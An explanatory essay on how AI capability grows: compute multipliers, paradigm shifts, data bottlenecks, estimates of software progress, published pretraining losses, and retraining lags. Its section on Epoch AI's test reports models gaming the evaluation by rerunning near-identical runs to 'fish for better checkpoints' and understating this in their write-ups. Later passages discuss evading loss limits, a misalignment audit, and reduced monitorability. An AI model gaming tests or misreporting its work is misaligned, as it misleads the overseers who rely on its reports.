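| Ten times the reinforcement learning compute | Almost no gain | A gain along the curve for R | Little gain if tasks are already the limit |
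| Ten times as many useful tasks | No gain | No gain unless A_R rises | A large gain if tasks were the limit |

Tasks matter for self-sustaining acceleration because AI can help write them. Better environments could raise capability while training compute stays fixed, which Ho mentions as a way AI research might escape a shortage of compute. But the quality of the tasks matters as much as their number. Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify the effects of even one badly designed reward, teaching a model to seek high scores instead of doing the task properly.

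A one-time multiplier is the crudest treatment, but it suits the public data best because it needs only benchmark scores and rough estimates of pretraining compute. Ho finds too little information on post-training compute to estimate a trend, and outsiders know even less about labs' collections of tasks, except that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments. A one-time multiplier may be good enough for comparing models a few months apart, but it can't show when reinforcement learning will run short of compute, suitable tasks or a strong enough base model.

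## New training paradigms

The gains from reinforcement learning were hard to express as a compute multiplier, although enough extra pretraining might have matched the early ones. A bigger change in training could produce gains that can't be usefully converted into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute.

In a two-stage model, a paradigm change alters how capability depends on compute, so that no single compute multiplier relates the old method to the new one. The size of the gain doesn't determine whether it counts. A method that needed a thousandth of the compute at every level of capability would be an enormous but ordinary improvement, because it would raise A a thousandfold and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A paradigm change could start with no advantage over the old method, as long as it gained more from added compute, such as twice as much from each tenfold increase.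 Paradigm changes also vary in degree, and the Transformer was a fairly mild one, since its multiplier over the LSTM grows only about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

A sudden jump in progress is weak evidence of a paradigm change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham documented a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss over time, but a new paradigm would show up in the relationship between loss and compute. The forum commenter gw considers ordinary research the default explanation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the trend changed at about that time.

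### Effective compute in old and new units

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute will add as much capability as it has in recent years. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a tenfold gain in efficiency counts as one year of progress. The paper estimates about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Thirty years of progress in one would take either a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or, more plausibly, a major paradigm shift that brought as much progress without much increase in effective compute.

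A reader objected that this last possibility makes no sense, because effective compute is the amount of compute the old methods would need for the same performance, so it has to rise whenever capability does, perhaps to infinity. The reply was a thought experiment in which each doubling of compute under a new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. In the table, the two methods start equal at 10²⁶ FLOP.

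| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs to match it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 500 |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 10³² | 250,000 |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ | 125 million |

A lab that moves from the top row to the bottom has raised its effective compute a billionfold in old units and eightfold in new ones. The same conversion applies if the lab keeps its chips and finds better algorithms. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, measured within the new paradigm, is about ten doublings, which in old units is a factor of 10³⁰, or the thirty years of progress in Forethought's paper. The objection is right if effective compute is measured in old units, and the reply is right if it is measured in new ones, so a figure for effective compute is hard to interpret without its reference method.

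With training compute fixed, the choice of units doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. In this example, A in old units is roughly the tenth power of A in new units, so its growth rate in old units is always about ten times as high, and the two rates rise and fall together. But mixing the units causes errors. A forecaster who assumed that A would keep growing tenfold a year in new units would be assuming ten years of old-style progress every year, and nothing about the new method guarantees that researchers could improve it that quickly.

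Gundlach and colleagues found with LSTMs that real estimates of A also depend on the reference. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the resulting error is small if AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Updating the reference this often would keep old baselines from inflating A, but a paradigm change would appear as a single jump, and the size of that jump would depend on how much compute the lab was using when it switched. After that, A would return to modest growth while capability rose much faster than before.

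### Learning from less data

One candidate for a paradigm change is a large gain in sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. People are far more sample-efficient than current AI. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, using perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ data points (one per second for 30 years). A language model trained with the same compute under Chinchilla scaling would have about 90 billion parameters and train on 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 1,800 times as many data points as in the human estimate, though a second of experience and a token are not equivalent.

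The brain looks less efficient with compute than with data. By Chinchilla scaling standards, it is far too large for the data it gets, and Forethought suggests that a smaller network trained on more data might match it with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. So a method that learned as people do might need less data but more compute. Measured by A, such a method would be a step backwards where data is plentiful.

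Where data is scarce, the same method could improve a model more than any compute multiplier would. In the Hoffmann formula, a lab that has used all D of its training tokens can still enlarge the model, but the loss can't fall below m + b/D^β. A method that got ten times as much out of each token would lower this limit to m + b/(10D)^β, which the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

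Recent experiments have produced more modest gains. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the model learns whether it failed but not where. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a method called SDPO that uses written feedback, such as an error message from a program:

1. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback.
2. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt.
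3. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it made with the feedback.

Each token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without feedback. If the error message lowers the probability of a faulty line's first token from 60 to 6 percent, that token gets an advantage of −2.3, while tokens unrelated to the error get about zero.

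*Self-Distillation Zero* trains a model using only feedback on whether its answers are right or wrong. The model writes an answer, revises it using that feedback, and then learns to predict what it would have written when revising. On mathematics and programming, the method improved two small models by at least 10 percent and beat GRPO with the same questions and number of training samples. This is a gain in sample efficiency, but the comparison used only one budget, so it can't show whether the advantage grows with scale.

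### Learning while in use

Another candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters while people use it. A frozen model can keep notes in a file or a long prompt, but its parameters don't change with use.

*Test-Time Self-Distillation* applies SDPO while a model is still working on a problem. The model updates its parameters from feedback on its failures, so it can keep learning after its attempts no longer fit in the prompt. Earlier methods of this kind needed a score that improved gradually, so with a pass-or-fail test they gave the model nothing to learn from until it had already found a solution.

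Learning one task after another is harder, because new training tends to damage old skills. *Denser ≠ Better* tested SDPO in this setting and found that it could speed up specialization in the subject of the training but did not prevent forgetting. Training could also collapse on material unlike what the model had seen. The limited published evidence suggests that updating a model for one problem is much closer to working than having it accumulate years of experience.

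A system that kept training on its own work would be hard to fit into a two-stage model, in which training ends before use begins. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then spends 10²⁴ FLOP a day on updates from its work. After 100 days, T has doubled without a new training run. Because the work produces the training data, part of the inference compute is also an input to training. Capability would then depend on what the model has done as well as on A and T, so two copies with different jobs would no longer be equally capable. Developers would also have to decide when to test a model that keeps changing.

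### Would a shortage of data slow the change?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job before it could do most work. It predicts that AI will first become superhuman at AI research, inside a data center, and then invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Those examples could be collected quickly, because 1,000 people in a job recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience.

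Skeptics doubt that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work in the physical world. Forethought replies that learning algorithms generalize well even though trained networks generalize badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control.

The article concedes that new paradigms would come with a "paradigm tax". An AI system that matches human researchers will have learned today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. When it invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such material will exist for the new method, so its research ability may drop back below human level until it generates that material or learns to manage with less.

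Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping its acceleration, because the proportional delay is about the same at every step. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. The argument depends heavily on the proportional delay staying constant. If each paradigm were further than the last from anything people had written about, and the three steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, every step would take 18 months. Forethought expects the proportional delay to shrink as learning methods improve, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

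Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, takes the opposing view in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He argues that much of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist. Judging which experiments are promising, or running a computing cluster the size of a small city, takes experience that people have never written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such problems would lengthen the process by several years. He also suspects that an automated researcher would be worse at inventing new paradigms in particular.

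Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning environments for AI developers, says the work already depends on scarce experts. For example, only a limited number of top specialists are available to hire for training models to resist hidden malicious instructions.

Forethought accepts that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which is most of Reed's argument. They disagree about what happens afterwards. Strong evidence that learning algorithms transfer between domains does little to resolve the question, because AI would first have to find a better algorithm. Human learning proves that such an algorithm is possible, but doesn't show how long automated researchers would take to discover it.

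### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results without internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with SDPO, which neither model had seen.

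Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by adapting methods it already had access to. It also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing.

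Three models that had some knowledge of the SDPO paper's method still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models evidently struggled to implement a new idea as well as to come up with one.

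This is one task built around one successful paper, and many human teams would also have failed to match the paper's result with the same budget. But nobody has shown that SDPO changes how capability scales with compute, and a method that did would presumably be harder to invent.

Models do much better when someone else chooses the problem. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert on each task with 2.3 times less experimental compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The ability of frontier models, measured as a compute multiplier, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but the same models' final scores show no change in trend.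 The estimated speed of progress in research ability therefore depends on the unit, much as effective compute does.

The company Prime Intellect had agents, also without internet access, work on optimizers in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, a multiplier of about 1.27. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were much better than the other models at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the best entries all resembled ones already in the literature.

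## How much recent progress came from outside larger pretraining runs

AI has improved quickly even though AI systems have yet to invent a new training paradigm. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs, because labs change their data, algorithms, reinforcement learning, scaffolds and training budgets at the same time and publish little about any of them.

### Software progress as a residual

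Most estimates of software progress are residuals. Researchers estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to software. Economists measure technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that extra labor and machinery don't explain.

Suppose the old methods would need 100 times the compute used for the previous model to match a new one. If outsiders believe the new model used 10 times as much compute as the previous one, they will conclude that software became 10 times as efficient. If it really used 5 times as much, software became 20 times as efficient.

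Such errors may be common. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Overestimating by the same factor every year wouldn't change the estimated growth rate, but an overestimate that grew every year would hide some of the software progress.

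The residual also depends on what a test allows. Benchmark scores come from finished models, so they reflect reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and sometimes tools and long reasoning. When Epoch AI checked whether progress had sped up since reasoning models arrived, one of its four measures showed no speedup. That measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

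### Estimates of the yearly rate

Researchers estimate the residual in two main ways. One is to pick a level of capability and track how fast the compute needed to reach it falls, which can give very inaccurate estimates when there are only a few models. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

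The other way is to fit a statistical model to compute, capability and time together. This depends less on individual pairs of AI models and more on assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low. For example, if small labs got into the dataset only because their methods were unusually good, compute would look less important than it is, and the estimate would overstate how much extra compute it would take to match any improvement. Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

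In 2025, Whitfill also published an estimate with Snodin and Becker, and Scher published another. The table compares these with the estimates by Ho and colleagues.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
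| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |

The first three ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the third covers several model families. The last two are 80 percent ranges that rest partly on judgment. The 2024 study's range is wider here than in the original paper because it uses updated data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses two other methods, which gave central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold.

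Dividing Ho's tenfold estimate by the threefold estimate for pretraining gives about 3.3, close to Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year for post-training. The match means very little, because the ranges overlap almost completely and every estimate except the first already includes some gains from post-training.

Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because quite different methods give estimates of that size. A simple comparison also supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates that this represents a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, or about 30- to 3,000-fold over five years.

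### The case for better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but Ho doubts that such changes could explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho considers the best on this question, thinks most of the gain came from data. Labs used to train on largely uncurated web text. They now filter it heavily, tune the mix of sources and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of what synthetic text can achieve. Labs also pay a lot for data, and the supplier Surge AI had over $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025.

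Labs' spending on data is only indirect evidence of its effect, because it reflects what labs believe. Patel and Han tested the effect more directly by holding compute fixed. They found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

But if those two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below every central estimate in the table. So even if better data is the largest part of what experiments have explained, much of the measured progress may remain unexplained. Scale-dependent improvements, which small experiments would miss, could account for some of the rest, as could post-training. Some may also be error in the yearly estimates.

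### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their models over several years, including some unreleased models. Outsiders had never had these figures before.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the phrase "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and its loss on the last is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test. On OpenAI's test, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 40 percent for the correct token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47 percent.

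The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's figures has an uncertainty range of roughly 4- to 10-fold, according to 机器之心. At the fitted rates, OpenAI's loss fell further in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. It went from 0.279 in mid-2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The second fall was nearly as large as the first but took seven months instead of twenty-two. Some of the difference comes from comparing an announced model with an internal one. The two companies' losses aren't comparable because they come from different test texts.

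Even within one company, the curve may be misleading. OpenAI's test set is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. GPT-4o also divided text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which changes the loss per token unless OpenAI corrected for it. The test consists of code, so a lab could lower the loss by training on more code without improving the model as much on other tasks.

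Neither company plotted loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, and this is a bigger gap for a two-stage model. The two companies' curves could have bent for different reasons. If the forum commenter gw is right that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then used chips it had accumulated, larger runs explain much of OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic, by contrast, attributes its recent gains mainly to algorithms.

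机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate nearly as much as the improvement in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in a research note of December 5, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models may have become much better at using long answers in 2024 and 2025, when loss was nearly flat, and better pretraining may have since replaced this source of gains as it slowed. The index would then keep rising at about the same rate, but for a different reason. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

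### A larger run, a new run or neither

Some progress needs no extra pretraining compute but still requires a new pretraining run. For example, a lab that finds better data can get a better model from the same compute, but it has to train on the data first. Improvements to reinforcement learning can be applied to a model the lab already has.

| Source of improvement | More pretraining compute per model | More pretraining needed | Pretraining loss |
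|---|---|---|---|
| A larger run | Yes | Yes, from the start | Falls |
| Better data or algorithms in a run of the same size | No | Yes, from the start | Falls |
| Further pretraining of an existing model | Some | Yes, but only the extra part | Falls |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | No | No | Unchanged |
| Better scaffolds or more inference compute | No | No | Unchanged |

Anthropic's compute figures are evidence against the first row for many of its models. The company puts most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, at under 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

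The same figures don't show that Anthropic made this progress without new pretraining. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the loss, so a falling loss means that pretraining itself improved. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to algorithms, but much of that growth probably still required more pretraining. It also required compute, which labs use heavily for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

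Capability gains at nearly constant loss roughly show how much progress came from outside pretraining. The scores here are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 lists them.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
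| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rose 49.4 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 of those points with no visible change in loss, and Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 over Fable 5 while loss fell by only 0.002. Together, these gains make up about 31 percent of the rise. OpenAI's models also rose 49.4 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 22 of those points, or 45 percent, came between GPT-4o and o3, when loss barely changed.

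These shares are probably too low, because they leave out whatever reinforcement learning and inference compute added while loss was falling. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in Don't Worry About the Vase, attributing nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Loss was almost flat over that period, apart from GPT-4.5.

The capability gained for a given drop in loss also varies. Fable 5.2 gained 4.8 points over Fable 5.1, almost the same as the gain in the previous step, but its loss fell about five times as much.

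### Releases on an unchanged base

Equal loss suggests that two models share a base, but doesn't prove it. A lab could pretrain a smaller, cheaper model to the same loss, or two unrelated models could happen to match. Developers rarely reveal which of their models come from the same pretraining run, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed that any of its 2026 models uses an unchanged base.

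The most likely case of progress without a larger pretraining run is at Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a loss of 0.250, the same as Fable 5, from June. A commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reads Anthropic's graph as confirming that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from one pretraining run. That is a reasonable guess, but the graph doesn't confirm it.

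Labs may continue pretraining an existing model more often than they train a new one from scratch or reuse a base model unchanged. In backslashN's thread, Nesov infers from the loss curves that both labs probably keep pretraining their existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining. If so, a series of falling losses can come from one long run that a lab pauses to release models. Improvements in data could then reach users in much less time than a full pretraining run takes.

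### Loss as a limit on capability

OpenAI's Pachocki published the loss data to support a proposal that AI labs adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss summarizes broad capability in one number and saturates more slowly than benchmark scores. Labs can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

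If algorithms keep improving, developers could train increasingly capable models without exceeding a limit on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models fell below it. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026. A model's loss at least reflects improvements in algorithms and data, and one METR employee, speaking personally, considers it a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

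Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had agreed in 2024 not to build models with a loss below 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable and had a loss of 0.902.

The second is that loss is easy to manipulate. A lab near the limit would want its loss to look high. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of predicting one token after another. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the final model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the lab would give up almost nothing. It could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making a worse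 product or lying about its results.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Labs might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not show up in the measured loss. Kaplan thinks this shift could be more dangerous than better pretraining, and cites as evidence an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

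Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize it was being tested. The audit also doesn't test the prediction directly, because it compares base models of different sizes after similar post-training, while the worry is about a small base model with far more reinforcement learning than usual.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that monitoring models can also improve with pretraining.

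Limits on pretraining also don't stop research. Lorica notes that labs could use the time to find better training methods, so the first model trained after a limit is raised might benefit from many improvements at once. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after reinforcement learning, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

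## The delay between a research result and a more capable model

The research-to-capability lag is the time between finding an improvement and using a system that benefits from it. It can be hours for a better prompt and months for a better pretraining method. The lag affects how quickly AI can help improve AI, since a system can help with research only once it is in use.

### From a finding to a system in use

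Researchers first try a new pretraining method on small models, then test it at larger scales, because its advantage may shrink or grow with compute. The lab then pretrains a full-size model with the method, post-trains the model, tests it for safety, and releases it.

A single small test takes hours or days. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, for models with about 1 billion parameters, pretraining and reinforcement learning each took several days and fine-tuning took a few hours. The experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) covered three sizes of Qwen3 model and took roughly 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs.

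Most methods need many such tests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step in a long exploration that includes models the company never releases and experiments at various scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but this share doesn't show how many months the exploration lasted.

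*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually good public record of the later steps. It describes a fully open family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes. The team spent the other nine on fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. They ran each of these stages several times with different settings, because theory gives little guidance on which settings will work.

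After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think, without any new pretraining.

The 56 days exclude the earlier research, in which the team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Frontier models also take longer. In March 2025, Davidson estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. A lab can use a new model in its own research before announcing it, so the wait for an announcement doesn't have to slow the feedback loop.

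A finding may also have to wait for the next run to start. Suppose a lab starts a pretraining run every six months and takes four months to train and test each model before putting it into use. A finding that arrives just before a run starts takes four months to reach a model in use, and one that arrives just after takes ten. The average is seven months, three of which are spent waiting for a run to start. Labs can shorten the wait by adding improvements partway through a run or by continuing to pretrain an existing model.

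The time between releases is a poor measure of the lag. In 2025 Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Google released four Gemini 4 models between September 30 and November 18, 2026, according to 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributes the faster schedule partly to AI that helps design, train and debug its successors. But a lab can train several models in parallel or make several from one pretraining run, so the four releases don't imply that Google completed four full development cycles in seven weeks.

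The table shows the usual route for each kind of gain. The fine-tuning times for a single server come from *MiST* (2026), which trained models for cybersecurity.

| Kind of gain | Small tests | Tests at scale | New pretraining | Post-training | Safety testing and release | Documented duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or scaffold | Yes | Rarely | No | No | If the gain is large | A few hours to two weeks for an automatic search |
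| Inference method | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | If the gain is large | – |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 to 35 hours on one eight-GPU server; two days for Olmo 3 |
| Reinforcement learning run | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 days for Olmo 3, then 21 more for Olmo 3.1 |
| New pretraining run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 56 days for Olmo 3; about three months of training at the frontier in 2025 |
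| New paradigm | Many rounds | Yes, at several scales | Yes | Yes, perhaps with new methods | Yes | – |

The durations cover the search or the training but leave out the earlier research and most of the testing before release. A new paradigm probably has the longest lag, because researchers have to learn how it scales and rebuild the surrounding methods before they can rely on it in a large run.

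### Davidson's retraining analysis

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examined how retraining would affect a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI has taken over AI research and better software speeds up the search for still better software. Davidson calls the analysis a rough research note, and it uses two approaches. Under both, retraining would not stop the acceleration, but the estimates of how much it would slow it differ.

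The first approach is theoretical and starts from a version of the Jones law of motion. Davidson's median estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, the lab alternates between improving its software and training the next model. To double the overall pace, it has to halve the time for both. Five doublings of software halve research time. The lab then uses a sixth to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves training time if the work can still spread across all the chips. The pace therefore doubles with every six software doublings instead of every five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

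The same reasoning always adds one doubling. This matters much more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast, because going from one doubling to two makes the acceleration take twice as long.

In Forethought's later simulation of the explosion's size, the extra doubling raised the chance of fitting three years of progress into one by 1 percentage point, and the chance of fitting ten years into one by 2 points. Random sampling may explain these small increases, but the extra doubling also makes progress slow more gradually once it starts to slow.

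Davidson's second approach is a spreadsheet model in which a lab has just trained an AI that can do all AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. In the version with retraining, the lab then uses half of its chips for research and the other half to keep training the AI. Better algorithms make each new day of training more valuable, but at first the added training is small compared with the original 100 days. Total effective training compute is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200.

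In the version without retraining, all the chips do research, and each better algorithm improves the AI immediately. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the equations. Davidson expects real software to reach some limit before then.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
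|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With the middle parameters, in the row where the pace of progress doubles every three doublings of software, retraining stretches the explosion from 5 months to 16, far more than the theory predicts. Without retraining, the first doubling of software takes about 1.2 months and each later one takes 79 percent as long as the one before (2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79), for a total of 5.8 months, close to the spreadsheet's 5. Under the theory, the pace with retraining should double every four doublings instead, for a total of about 7.5 months.

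Davidson attributes the difference to the length of the first training run. In the theory, labs gradually shorten their runs as software progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when progress becomes very fast. The spreadsheet starts with software doubling every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while a training run still takes 100 days. Starting with a 30-day run cuts the slowdown from about threefold to twofold. Retraining therefore slows progress more if AI takes over research suddenly than if labs anticipate it.

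Waiting for models to train explains only part of the difference. The version with retraining also gives half the chips to training, so research starts at half speed. That alone would double the times in the column without retraining, which could account for most of the slowdown with a 30-day run.

### Whether training runs would get shorter

So far, training runs have become longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Labs have evidently used their better algorithms to make models more capable, and have also been willing to train for longer.

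But a training run can be too long, because a lab that starts later can use better methods and chips. If a lab starts training L years before a fixed deadline, its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months.

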